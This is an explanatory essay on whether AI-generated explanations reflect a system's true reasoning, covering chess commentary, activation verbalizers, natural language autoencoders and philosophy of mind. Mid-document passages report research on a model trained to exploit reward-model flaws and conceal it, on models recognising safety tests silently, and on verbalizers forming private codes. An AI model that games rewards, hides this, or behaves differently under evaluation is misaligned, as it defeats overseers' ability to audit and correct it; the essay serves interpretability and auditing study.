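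In the strategy game StarCraft, GPT-4o could work out the agent's action from 76.4 percent of the explanations. It could do so from 58.2 percent of those written by a model that had only learned to imitate example explanations, and from 45.5 percent of those written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no special training. Because an explanation could give away the action simply by naming it, the team also blanked out any action stated outright. The 76.4 percent score fell only slightly, to 74.3 percent.

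The team ran the same comparison on maths questions, where the "decision" is the correct answer. o3-mini scored 73.9 percent, 6.5 points below the specially trained model. On StarCraft, the gap was 30.9 points. A good mathematician can explain the right answer without knowing anything about whoever gave it. The larger gap on StarCraft therefore suggests that the training taught the model something specific about the agents' policy.

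The human test used maths questions. Each of 45 people read three explanations and chose an answer, and they were right 89.2 percent of the time with the new method, against 63.5 percent with the next best. The explanations led people to correct answers, but the test doesn't show whether people can use them to understand a game-playing agent.

Even a perfect prediction score would not prove that the reasons are right. Suppose a StarCraft unit retreats whenever two enemies are close, and units near two enemies usually have low health. If an explanation said the unit was retreating because of its low health, readers would still predict its action correctly nearly every time. Yang and colleagues reward reasons for being useful to a reader, so a false reason can earn the reward if it usually occurs alongside the true one. Checking whether a healthy unit retreats from two enemies would show which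 reason was right.

In the rescue game, accurate predictions and accurate explanations did not always go together. Given the raw record of the fixed-route agent, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65 percent of the time but never gave the right reason. It noticed that the agent moved north and south, but not that it was following a set path. When the rescue-first agent was about to reach its goal, explanations based on the decision path were right about the goal every time but about the next move only 40 percent of the time, because the path contained nothing about what the agent would do after reaching the goal.

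### A chess engine with a commentator

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and plays far better than any human, without help from a language model. It outputs moves and scores but no reasons. When a language model adds the reasons, the strength of the move can make them seem more trustworthy than they are.

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured what the engine contributes to such commentary. They gave language models 325 pairs of a position and a move, and asked for explanations suited to a club player. Most models did this twice, once on their own and once with access to Stockfish and to tools that check where the pieces are and what they attack. The score for detecting bad moves runs from 0 to 100, and both missed mistakes and false alarms lower it.

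| Model | Access to engine and tools | Bad-move detection | False claims | Experts' ideas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 12.5 | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 97.6 | 9.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 22.2 | 20.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 93.0 | 13.4% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 23.9 | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 83.9 | 14.6% | 53.2% |

The verdict on the move comes from the engine. GPT-5.4 could hardly tell a blunder from a good move without it, but was almost always right with it. Part of that improvement is to be expected, since the answer key also came from an engine. Hebbar and colleagues say the improvement mainly shows that the models are using engine evidence, not getting better at chess.

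The engine did not always improve the models' reasons. GPT-5.4 covered no more of the ideas that human experts had considered important with the engine than without it. Its commentary therefore combined the engine's verdict with its own choice of what to talk about. The other two models covered more of the experts' ideas with the engine, so an engine can help a commentator find better reasons, but both still missed over 40 percent of those ideas.

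Many of the false claims are easy to believe. One comment praised a queen move for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop and preparing to advance along an open file. The queen did move to the centre, but it didn't attack the bishop, and a pawn was blocking the file. A reader who knows that the move is good has little reason to check the explanation.

The team used GPT-5.4 with chess tools to judge the commentary. On a sample of 50 claims, it agreed with individual human players 69 to 83 percent of the time, while the players agreed with each other 73 to 91 percent of the time. The error rates are therefore estimates, but the engine's effect on bad-move detection is far too large for the judge's mistakes to explain.

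### Reasons that fit only one board

A comment can be true of the position and still have nothing to do with why the move is good. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested for this by showing language models positions that arise after the engine's best move and after a weaker one. The models had to find a feature that distinguishes the two groups and write it as a small program that outputs true or false. The researchers then ran each program on 24 new positions:

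- eight where the best move had kept its advantage
- eight that followed the weaker move
- eight "nearby" positions, where the best move was followed by a later error that lost the advantage

A feature's score is its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent on average, and the best of the eight models scored 17.3 percent. One of Fable 5's features was that White's queen stood on one particular square and Black's on another. This was true of all the good examples it had seen, but also of the nearby positions where the advantage had disappeared.

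Press and Golubev got better results by having the models collect general ideas first. They kept an idea, such as an unstoppable advanced pawn, only if it was more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and then looked for ideas that fitted the move. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 percent, still below the roughly 35 percent that tossing a coin for each of the 24 positions would average under the same scoring rule. The ideas do worse than a coin because the nearby positions look so much like the good ones.

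Better scores would still not show that the engine chose a move for the reasons given. The general ideas come from statistics about who tends to win, while the engine may have chosen the move because of a specific sequence twelve moves deep. Press and Golubev say they measure how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the ideas match the engine's internal reasoning.

### Connecting the commentator to the engine

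Two groups have tried to capture more of the engine's reasoning by feeding its activations directly into a language model. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the same system. A language model scored the commentary from 0 to 1, giving it 0.13 with no engine, 0.40 with the engine's output as text, and 0.75 with the activations as well. When the researchers shuffled the signals from the activations, performance fell back towards that of the text-only version, so the commentary depended on what those signals contained.

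The judge's score was also the reward during training, so all the trained versions may have learned to write what the judge likes. That can't easily explain the gap between 0.40 and 0.75, because the text-only version was trained with the same reward. Twelve skilled players preferred the commentary from the version with activations in 72.2 percent of comparisons, and gave it a larger lead for insight than for accuracy. But people's impression of insight is weak evidence that the reasons came from the engine. Participants in the rescue study liked explanations they knew didn't fit.

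*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a system built from a small language model and the chess network Leela. QUEEN chooses its own moves and plays nearly as well as a typical grandmaster. An early version had a rating of 1782, but a copy of that version trained without Leela had a rating of 514, which is what a system that loses every game would get. QUEEN's playing strength therefore depends on Leela, which also plays extremely well without the language model.

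But in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN isn't copying Leela's move and attaching an explanation afterwards. The result is evidence against copying, but a language model can just as easily attach an explanation to a move it chose itself.

QUEEN's prose scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although its playing strength was more than 600 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so the scores may be biased towards its own style. Even so, the result suggests that strong moves and convincing reasons can come from different parts of a system, and that improving one may not improve the other.

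*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) notes that chess commentary systems have generally been able to see the move they were explaining, and that earlier work did not test whether an explanation identifies the move it is supposed to justify. Hiding the move, as Yang's team hid the StarCraft action, would be a good start. A harder test would change the position. If the commentary says a knight retreated because of a bishop's threat, someone can block the bishop's diagonal with a pawn and run the engine again. If the knight still retreats in several versions of the position where the bishop is harmless, the commentator probably came up with that reason itself.

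## Do descriptions of a neural network's activations report its knowledge or the describer's?

Language models given a chess engine's activations wrote commentary that depended on those activations, but nobody could list what the engine had learned and check the commentary against it. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by planting made-up facts in a network and checking whether the model that describes its activations reports those facts. Activations are numbers, so the describing model has to supply all the wording.

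A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes another network's activations as input and describes them in words. AI developers hope to use verbalizers to discover things that a network's own answers leave out, such as a hidden goal. But the verbalizer is often a copy of the network it describes, or a model trained on much of the same text, so both have learned many of the same facts. If a description mentions that Japan uses the yen, that fact could have come from either network.

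### Two ways to put activations into words

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every word fragment. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two designs that pass these numbers to a verbalizer:

- *Patchscopes* needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The currency of X is", and replaces the verbalizer's numbers for X with the target's numbers for one word fragment. The verbalizer then completes the sentence. Li and colleagues repeated this at every layer of the verbalizer and accepted the result if any attempt contained the right answer.
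- *Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on questions about activations. The researcher then inserts the target's numbers for every fragment of a text, all from one layer, and asks a question in plain English. The verbalizer gives one answer.

Earlier studies tested verbalizers on simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. In the currency test, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues added a control in which the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the proportion of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact, for two 8-billion-parameter models.

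| What the language model received | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, through LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, through Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The text, without activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither design beat a model that had no access to the target. The LIT verbalizer did use the activations, because it never saw the text and they were its only evidence that the question was about Japan. But given "Japan", it could supply "yen" from its own training.

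To check whether this was possible, the team trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover the question's subject and then answer from its own knowledge.

Some developers now train verbalizers to recover the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that reads Llama's activations this way. It scored 0.624 on questions about the activations' content, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA, the approach behind LIT. Recovering the text is useful, but people who audit a network usually have it already.

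### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues then gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They wrote biographies of invented people and trained the target on them. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The team made three versions of the data:

- In the first, the traits fitted the names. Someone with a Japanese name might come from Japan, for example.
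- In the second, they shuffled the traits among the people.
- In the third, both the people and their traits were made up.

The table shows how often each method named the right country.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Traits shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Traits made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72 percent in the first version doesn't show that the verbalizer recovered what the target had learned from its activations, because the verbalizer could guess a country from a name without having encountered the person. Its accuracy disappeared when the names no longer helped. When it was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled traits, its answers matched the original traits more often than the shuffled ones. Similarly, when typists and helpers saw different pictures, the answers matched what the helpers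 had seen.

In another experiment, the team reversed the roles. They trained the verbalizer on made-up people and gave it activations from a target model, an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The table compares the actual verbalizer's average score over the six traits with its score when the target had also been trained on such people.

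| Who had learned about the made-up people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each trait had at most ten possible values. But the scores were no lower when the target had no information about the traits.

The zeros for made-up traits are harder to interpret. The team had confirmed that the target could answer questions about these people, but the answers may not have been in the activations that the verbalizer received. In the later experiment, a linear probe trained on the target's activations identified the traits of new people only 18 to 38 percent of the time. If a probe can barely find a fact, it isn't fair to attribute the verbalizer's failure to report it entirely to the verbalizer. This doesn't apply to the last experiment, where the verbalizer reported facts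 that the target had never learned.

Li and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models, and most of their tests involved answering questions. A question gives the verbalizer something to guess at, so it might behave differently without one.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a natural language autoencoder (NLA) works:

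1. Take one activation from the middle or later layers of the target network.
2. Insert it into the prompt of a verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only this description to a *reconstructor*, another copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It outputs a list of numbers.
4. Compare this list with the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer.

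The *reconstruction score* measures how close the match is:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect match scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

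The score does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, and an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. The team therefore first trained it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. The verbalizer thus learned to describe a network's thoughts from a third model's guesses about them, and this stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

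The descriptions led to some real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The team then looked for a cause and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

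In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This effect on the model's behaviour is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using.

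The most ambitious test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models are the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. AI agents with an NLA could discover the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing this data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

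But that verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned about the fictitious study. In Li and colleagues' last experiment, the verbalizer gave facts that it had learned and the target had not, and this one could have done the same. An auditor might not mind, since knowledge in a copy is still evidence about the original, but the activations may have contributed less than the result suggests. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the study without help from the activations.

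Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against taking the descriptions literally. One description, produced from a text about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The descriptions were right about a text's theme more often than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

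### Can a false description pass?

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain information about the activation. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out an activation without correctly describing what it does.

They imagine an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", where the network is in fact preparing to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right list of numbers. In that case, three quite different descriptions get the same score (the 0.8 here is only an illustration):

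| Description | What it tells a reader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is softening bad news | What the activation does | 0.8 |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" | Only when it occurs | 0.8 |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | Something false | 0.8 |

In practice, the extra words would probably change the rebuilt activation a little. But the score would then rise if they moved it closer to the original, whether or not they were true. Changing the activation and watching the network's replies, as in the rabbit experiment, would distinguish the first description from the third.

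*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction scores would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would confuse the two animals every time. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the descriptions will inform a reader correctly.

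Denamganaï cites a less extreme case from practice, in which an NLA was first trained on implausible descriptions. It ended with nearly the same reconstruction score as an ordinary NLA, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

Anthropic's team had some evidence for the score. Removing a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject also did more damage than removing a false claim on an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score reflects closeness to the subject rather than truth. These tests covered only claims about the text, because nobody knew which claims about the network's thinking were true.

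The lack of an answer key matters for one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions at 50 positions in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts generally led to fewer flags.

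Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the network tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But an activation that responded to artificial wording or exam-style formatting would produce the same results. The experiments therefore confirm that the network registers some difference, but not the verbalizer's statement that the network believes it is being tested.

### Checking the claims one by one

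Anthropic released NLAs for four open models, which let other researchers check individual claims in the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each claim with the text the target model was processing. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave his surname as Gellell, then called him Tracy Ellzell.

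The same descriptions were still useful. Using only a description, another language model correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about features of the text such as its topic, tense and language. It also chose the true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. In the description of the singer, for example, "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are wrong, but they resemble "Grizzell" closely enough to identify the right text in a list.

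However, a claim can be "unsupported by the text" and still be true. When Opus 4.6 reached the line break in its couplet, the text mentioned a carrot but no rabbit. A judge that saw only the text would probably count the rabbit as an invention, although it was the most informative word in the description. The method is meant to find things that aren't in the text, so this measure penalises some of its successes along with its mistakes. This flaw in the measure can hardly explain the three wrong names for one singer, though.

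Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstruction score rose. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for its Claude models, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which claims in a description the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative and measured whether the rebuilt activation got worse. The descriptions reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0, but only about 2 percent of the specific claims made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction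 depended mostly on the description's general subject.

The true figure is probably higher than 2 percent, because in a check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Linear probes still support the main conclusion. They recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as the general subject. Apparently, many of the details were missing from the activation and the verbalizer filled them in.

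Dingeto also built small artificial texts from templates, so that every fact in them was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor find the right numbers. When a separately trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, most of the false wording stopped helping, but the true claims still helped.

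Private codes seem to be less of a problem in the larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two released NLAs, but readers had trouble with the descriptions from both.

Those readers were mostly language models, and their task was to choose the true account of a conversation over false ones. Denamganaï scored them on a scale where 0 percent meant doing no better than with shuffled evidence and 100 percent meant a perfect ranking. With the descriptions for Qwen, readers did well when the false accounts were about other conversations, and most scores were over 58 percent. When the false accounts changed only one or two details of the right conversation, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12 percent for Qwen and about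 25 percent for Gemma. The same model scored at least 92 percent when it read the conversation itself.

A reader who has the conversation doesn't need an NLA for this, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the network's answer, which the conversation alone can't settle. Running the network again without the hint settled it. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

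### Attempts to repair the method

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the description is "horizontal". That rules out two of the four possibilities. But left and right cancel out when averaged, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful description.

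The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor tell them apart, so the verbalizer gets a reward for it. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or failed to support.

| Target network | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
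|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

On average, the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions, and they were better written. But most of their claims still had no support in the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that better feedback on the reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

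A more direct fix is to reward true statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that the text contradicted. The remaining claims became substantially more accurate. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which helped avoid penalties. The reward also has no effect on claims that the text can't confirm or contradict, which are the ones an auditor cares about most.

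Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target network rather than the verbalizer's training. While the network is learning, RECAP adds small linear predictors that must predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the network to keep those facts easy to read. With the artificial texts, newly trained verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

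RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. New verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly 44 to 46 percent of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. A new linear probe, which could check what the verbalizer wrote, did better. Given a true claim and a false one, it rated the true one higher 96 percent of the time, against 82 percent without RECAP. It still detected false claims when an adversary had edited the descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high. Any loss in the network's ordinary performance was too small to measure reliably.

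The drawback of RECAP is that developers have to choose the facts in advance and train the network accordingly. It could make it easier to check whether a network's activations represent a known danger, but it would not have helped anyone notice that Opus 4.6 mistook an English speaker for a Russian, because nobody had thought to look for that.

### When a description beats the text

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, a model given the text did as well as a verbalizer given the activations. Bazzani and Mossing found questions where a model given the text did worse. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, when a passage of prose was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. Qwen answered once from the text and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations while reading that text. It answered better from the descriptions for almost all of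 the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

The activations therefore contained clues that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. It is less certain whether Qwen had already worked out the answer. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may have drawn a conclusion from clues that Qwen had not put together. The answers could also be inferred from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

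### Networks with a secret word

The best evidence for verbalizers comes from networks trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the four open models with released NLAs and made three altered copies of each, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They applied the original verbalizers, which had not been trained on the altered copies or their secrets. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

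The researchers also compared the three copies on identical text that contained none of the words. The descriptions included a network's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The text and the verbalizer were the same every time, so the change from "moon" to "ship" had to come from the target's activations. The test of the fictitious Oxford study lacked this control.

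These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments with invented people, because the two tests require different kinds of knowledge. "Moon" is a familiar word, and training a network to hint at it constantly probably keeps the idea active throughout a conversation, so a verbalizer only has to recognise it. For the invented people, the verbalizer had to identify which trait the target connected with a particular name. The methods also differed, so running an NLA on the people with shuffled traits would be a useful next step.

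An auditor who doesn't know the secret also has to recognise it among many descriptions that don't mention it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied this problem for *activation oracles*, verbalizers that answer questions about activations. When the oracle had to write its own answer, agreement among twenty attempts was the best guide to its reliability. A failure to name the word is weaker evidence, because a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle stating it, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes. Current oracles also often give vague or invented answers, according to Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

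Comparing an altered network with the original can make the secret easier to find. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same neutral prompt through both networks, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The subtraction removes most of what the two networks share and leaves what the secret-word training changed.

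A verbalizer trained on ordinary activations might not work on the difference between two activations, so the team first tested it on word puzzles. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and checked whether the description included "queen". At the best position, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

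The team then tested 20 secret words in each of the four models and recovered most of them. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the altered network didn't have to answer anything. As a control, they counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of the other networks. Most secret words appeared mainly for the network that was hiding them, but the verbalizers mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every network. Someone who saw only the results for those two words would have mistaken the verbalizers' habits for evidence of a secret word.

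After further training on activation differences, Qwen's verbalizer named the secret word 35.8 percent of the time, up from 9.2 percent, when tested on words not used in that training. It rarely named the wrong secret. Gemma's verbalizer improved only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

Verbalizers did less well when the hidden change was a behavior. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested them on three networks that other researchers had trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent used their descriptions to work out what the training had changed, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. A method that combines several simpler ways of reading the differences did best, with 3.55. An agent that could only ask the networks questions averaged 1.80.

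The NLA's descriptions usually began by naming a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned risky investments only in passing. The genre labels appeared in almost every description, so the agent took them for the main change and usually overlooked the harmful advice.

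## Is there always a fact about whose intelligence it is?

In the secret-word experiments, researchers changed only the network and the description changed with it, so everyone could agree that the word came from the network. But people can agree on every result of this kind and still disagree about whose intelligence they are seeing. The chess system QUEEN, for example, owes its strength to the chess network Leela but often picks a different move, so one person might credit its chess to Leela and another to QUEEN.

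Philosophers and biologists have defended four answers to questions like this. The first is that an ability belongs to the part that produces it, and the second is that it belongs to the whole set-up. The third is that having a mind just means behaving in ways that people can best predict by assuming there is one. The fourth is that the answer depends on who is asking and which tools they use.

### Taking parts away

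On the simplest view, an ability sits in some part of a set-up, and an experimenter can find that part by removing parts until the ability disappears. Hans failed when blinders hid the questioner, so the answers came from the questioner. Leela plays superb chess with no language model attached, so that ability is Leela's. The great advantage of this view is that an experiment can disprove a claim about where an ability sits.

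Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives a reason for looking inside the system. If whether something has a mind depended only on the observer, he argues, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because a man inside it is matching symbols he doesn't understand. Searle thinks that once we knew about the man, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

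However, a part often has several functions or shares one with other parts. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, recall that geneticists and neuroscientists both had to give up the idea that each part has a single function. Bongard has shown that sound waves passing through a bed of grains can carry out several logical operations in the same place at the same time. Removing some of the grains might disturb all of those operations.

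Planarian flatworms are an even harder case. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers trained the worms and cut them up. The tail pieces grew new brains and retained what the worms had learned. The original brain may still have had a role in the memory, even though the memory survived without it. These results show that an ability can have several locations or move between them, but not that it can have none, since the memory was still in the worm.

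### Crediting the whole set-up

In Searle's best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese. He follows an English rulebook that matches Chinese symbols by their shapes, and passes symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The man does everything a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

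According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that a story was about hamburgers.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro objects that no single neuron understands anything either, yet people do. This is a good objection to any argument that a whole understands nothing because one of its parts doesn't. But it shows only that the whole room might understand Chinese, not that it does.

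The same goes for a talking houseplant. The plant, probe and language model can together hold a sensible conversation about watering, so the whole system has that ability, but this doesn't settle which parts it needs. A person with a calculator and a fern on the desk can do long division, and could do it just as well without the fern.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, are more selective. They argue that things outside the body can be part of a mind when they play an active role in its thinking. One of their examples, as Gertler summarises it, is a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her and uses all the time. Another is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what other people would remember. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for everyone else, so they see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside his head. *The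 Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the four features they consider important:

- Otto always has the notebook, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers did not intend these as strict requirements, but a translator that someone attaches to a basil plant for an afternoon meets none of them. It is gone by evening, and the basil never consults it, accepts its output or stores anything in it. Attaching it permanently would hardly help. Plantbot, for example, always carries its language models, but the plant on top doesn't use them to decide anything.

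The plant's owner is much more like Otto. An owner who checks the app every morning for years and waters without a second thought may well have extended their own mind, not the plant's. The case for QUEEN is also stronger than the case for the basil. Its language model learned to play while connected to Leela and depends on it, so it seems reasonable to say that the pair plays chess.

### Attributing a mind because it helps with prediction

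The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict behaviour. The first uses the laws of physics, and the second relies on what something is designed to do. *Interrogating artificial agency* gives the example of a thermostat, where someone could describe the circuit in physical terms and still miss its purpose. The third is the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that something has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, something that people can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs.

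Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess computer from about ten trillion of these squares. An observer could predict what it would do by applying the rule to every square through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the computer might play badly, but it would take far less work.

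Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data point by point. For example, a picture of 900 dots might be described as "ten black, ten white, repeated, except for these dots". People can also make money by betting on a real pattern, whereas Dennett says people have got rich from astrology only by selling it.

Donald Davidson's *principle of charity* holds that an interpreter can work out what speakers' words mean only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. If a stranger looks at the rain and makes a remark, the interpreter has to assume that the remark is probably true and probably about the rain. People have no other way to learn what others think, which is the best argument for taking successful interpretation seriously.

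A language model can extend this charity to anything. It has learned from human writing which reasons make sense in which situations, so it can supply sensible reasons for a cactus or a random number generator. In the rescue game, GPT-4 gave the explore-first engineer a reasonable motive that belonged to a different agent. A model's success in making sense of something is therefore no evidence that the thing has a mind.

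Dennett's test is stronger because the description must also improve predictions. "I'm worried about my roots" would have to help someone predict what the plant does next more accurately than they could from "soil moisture 11 percent" alone.

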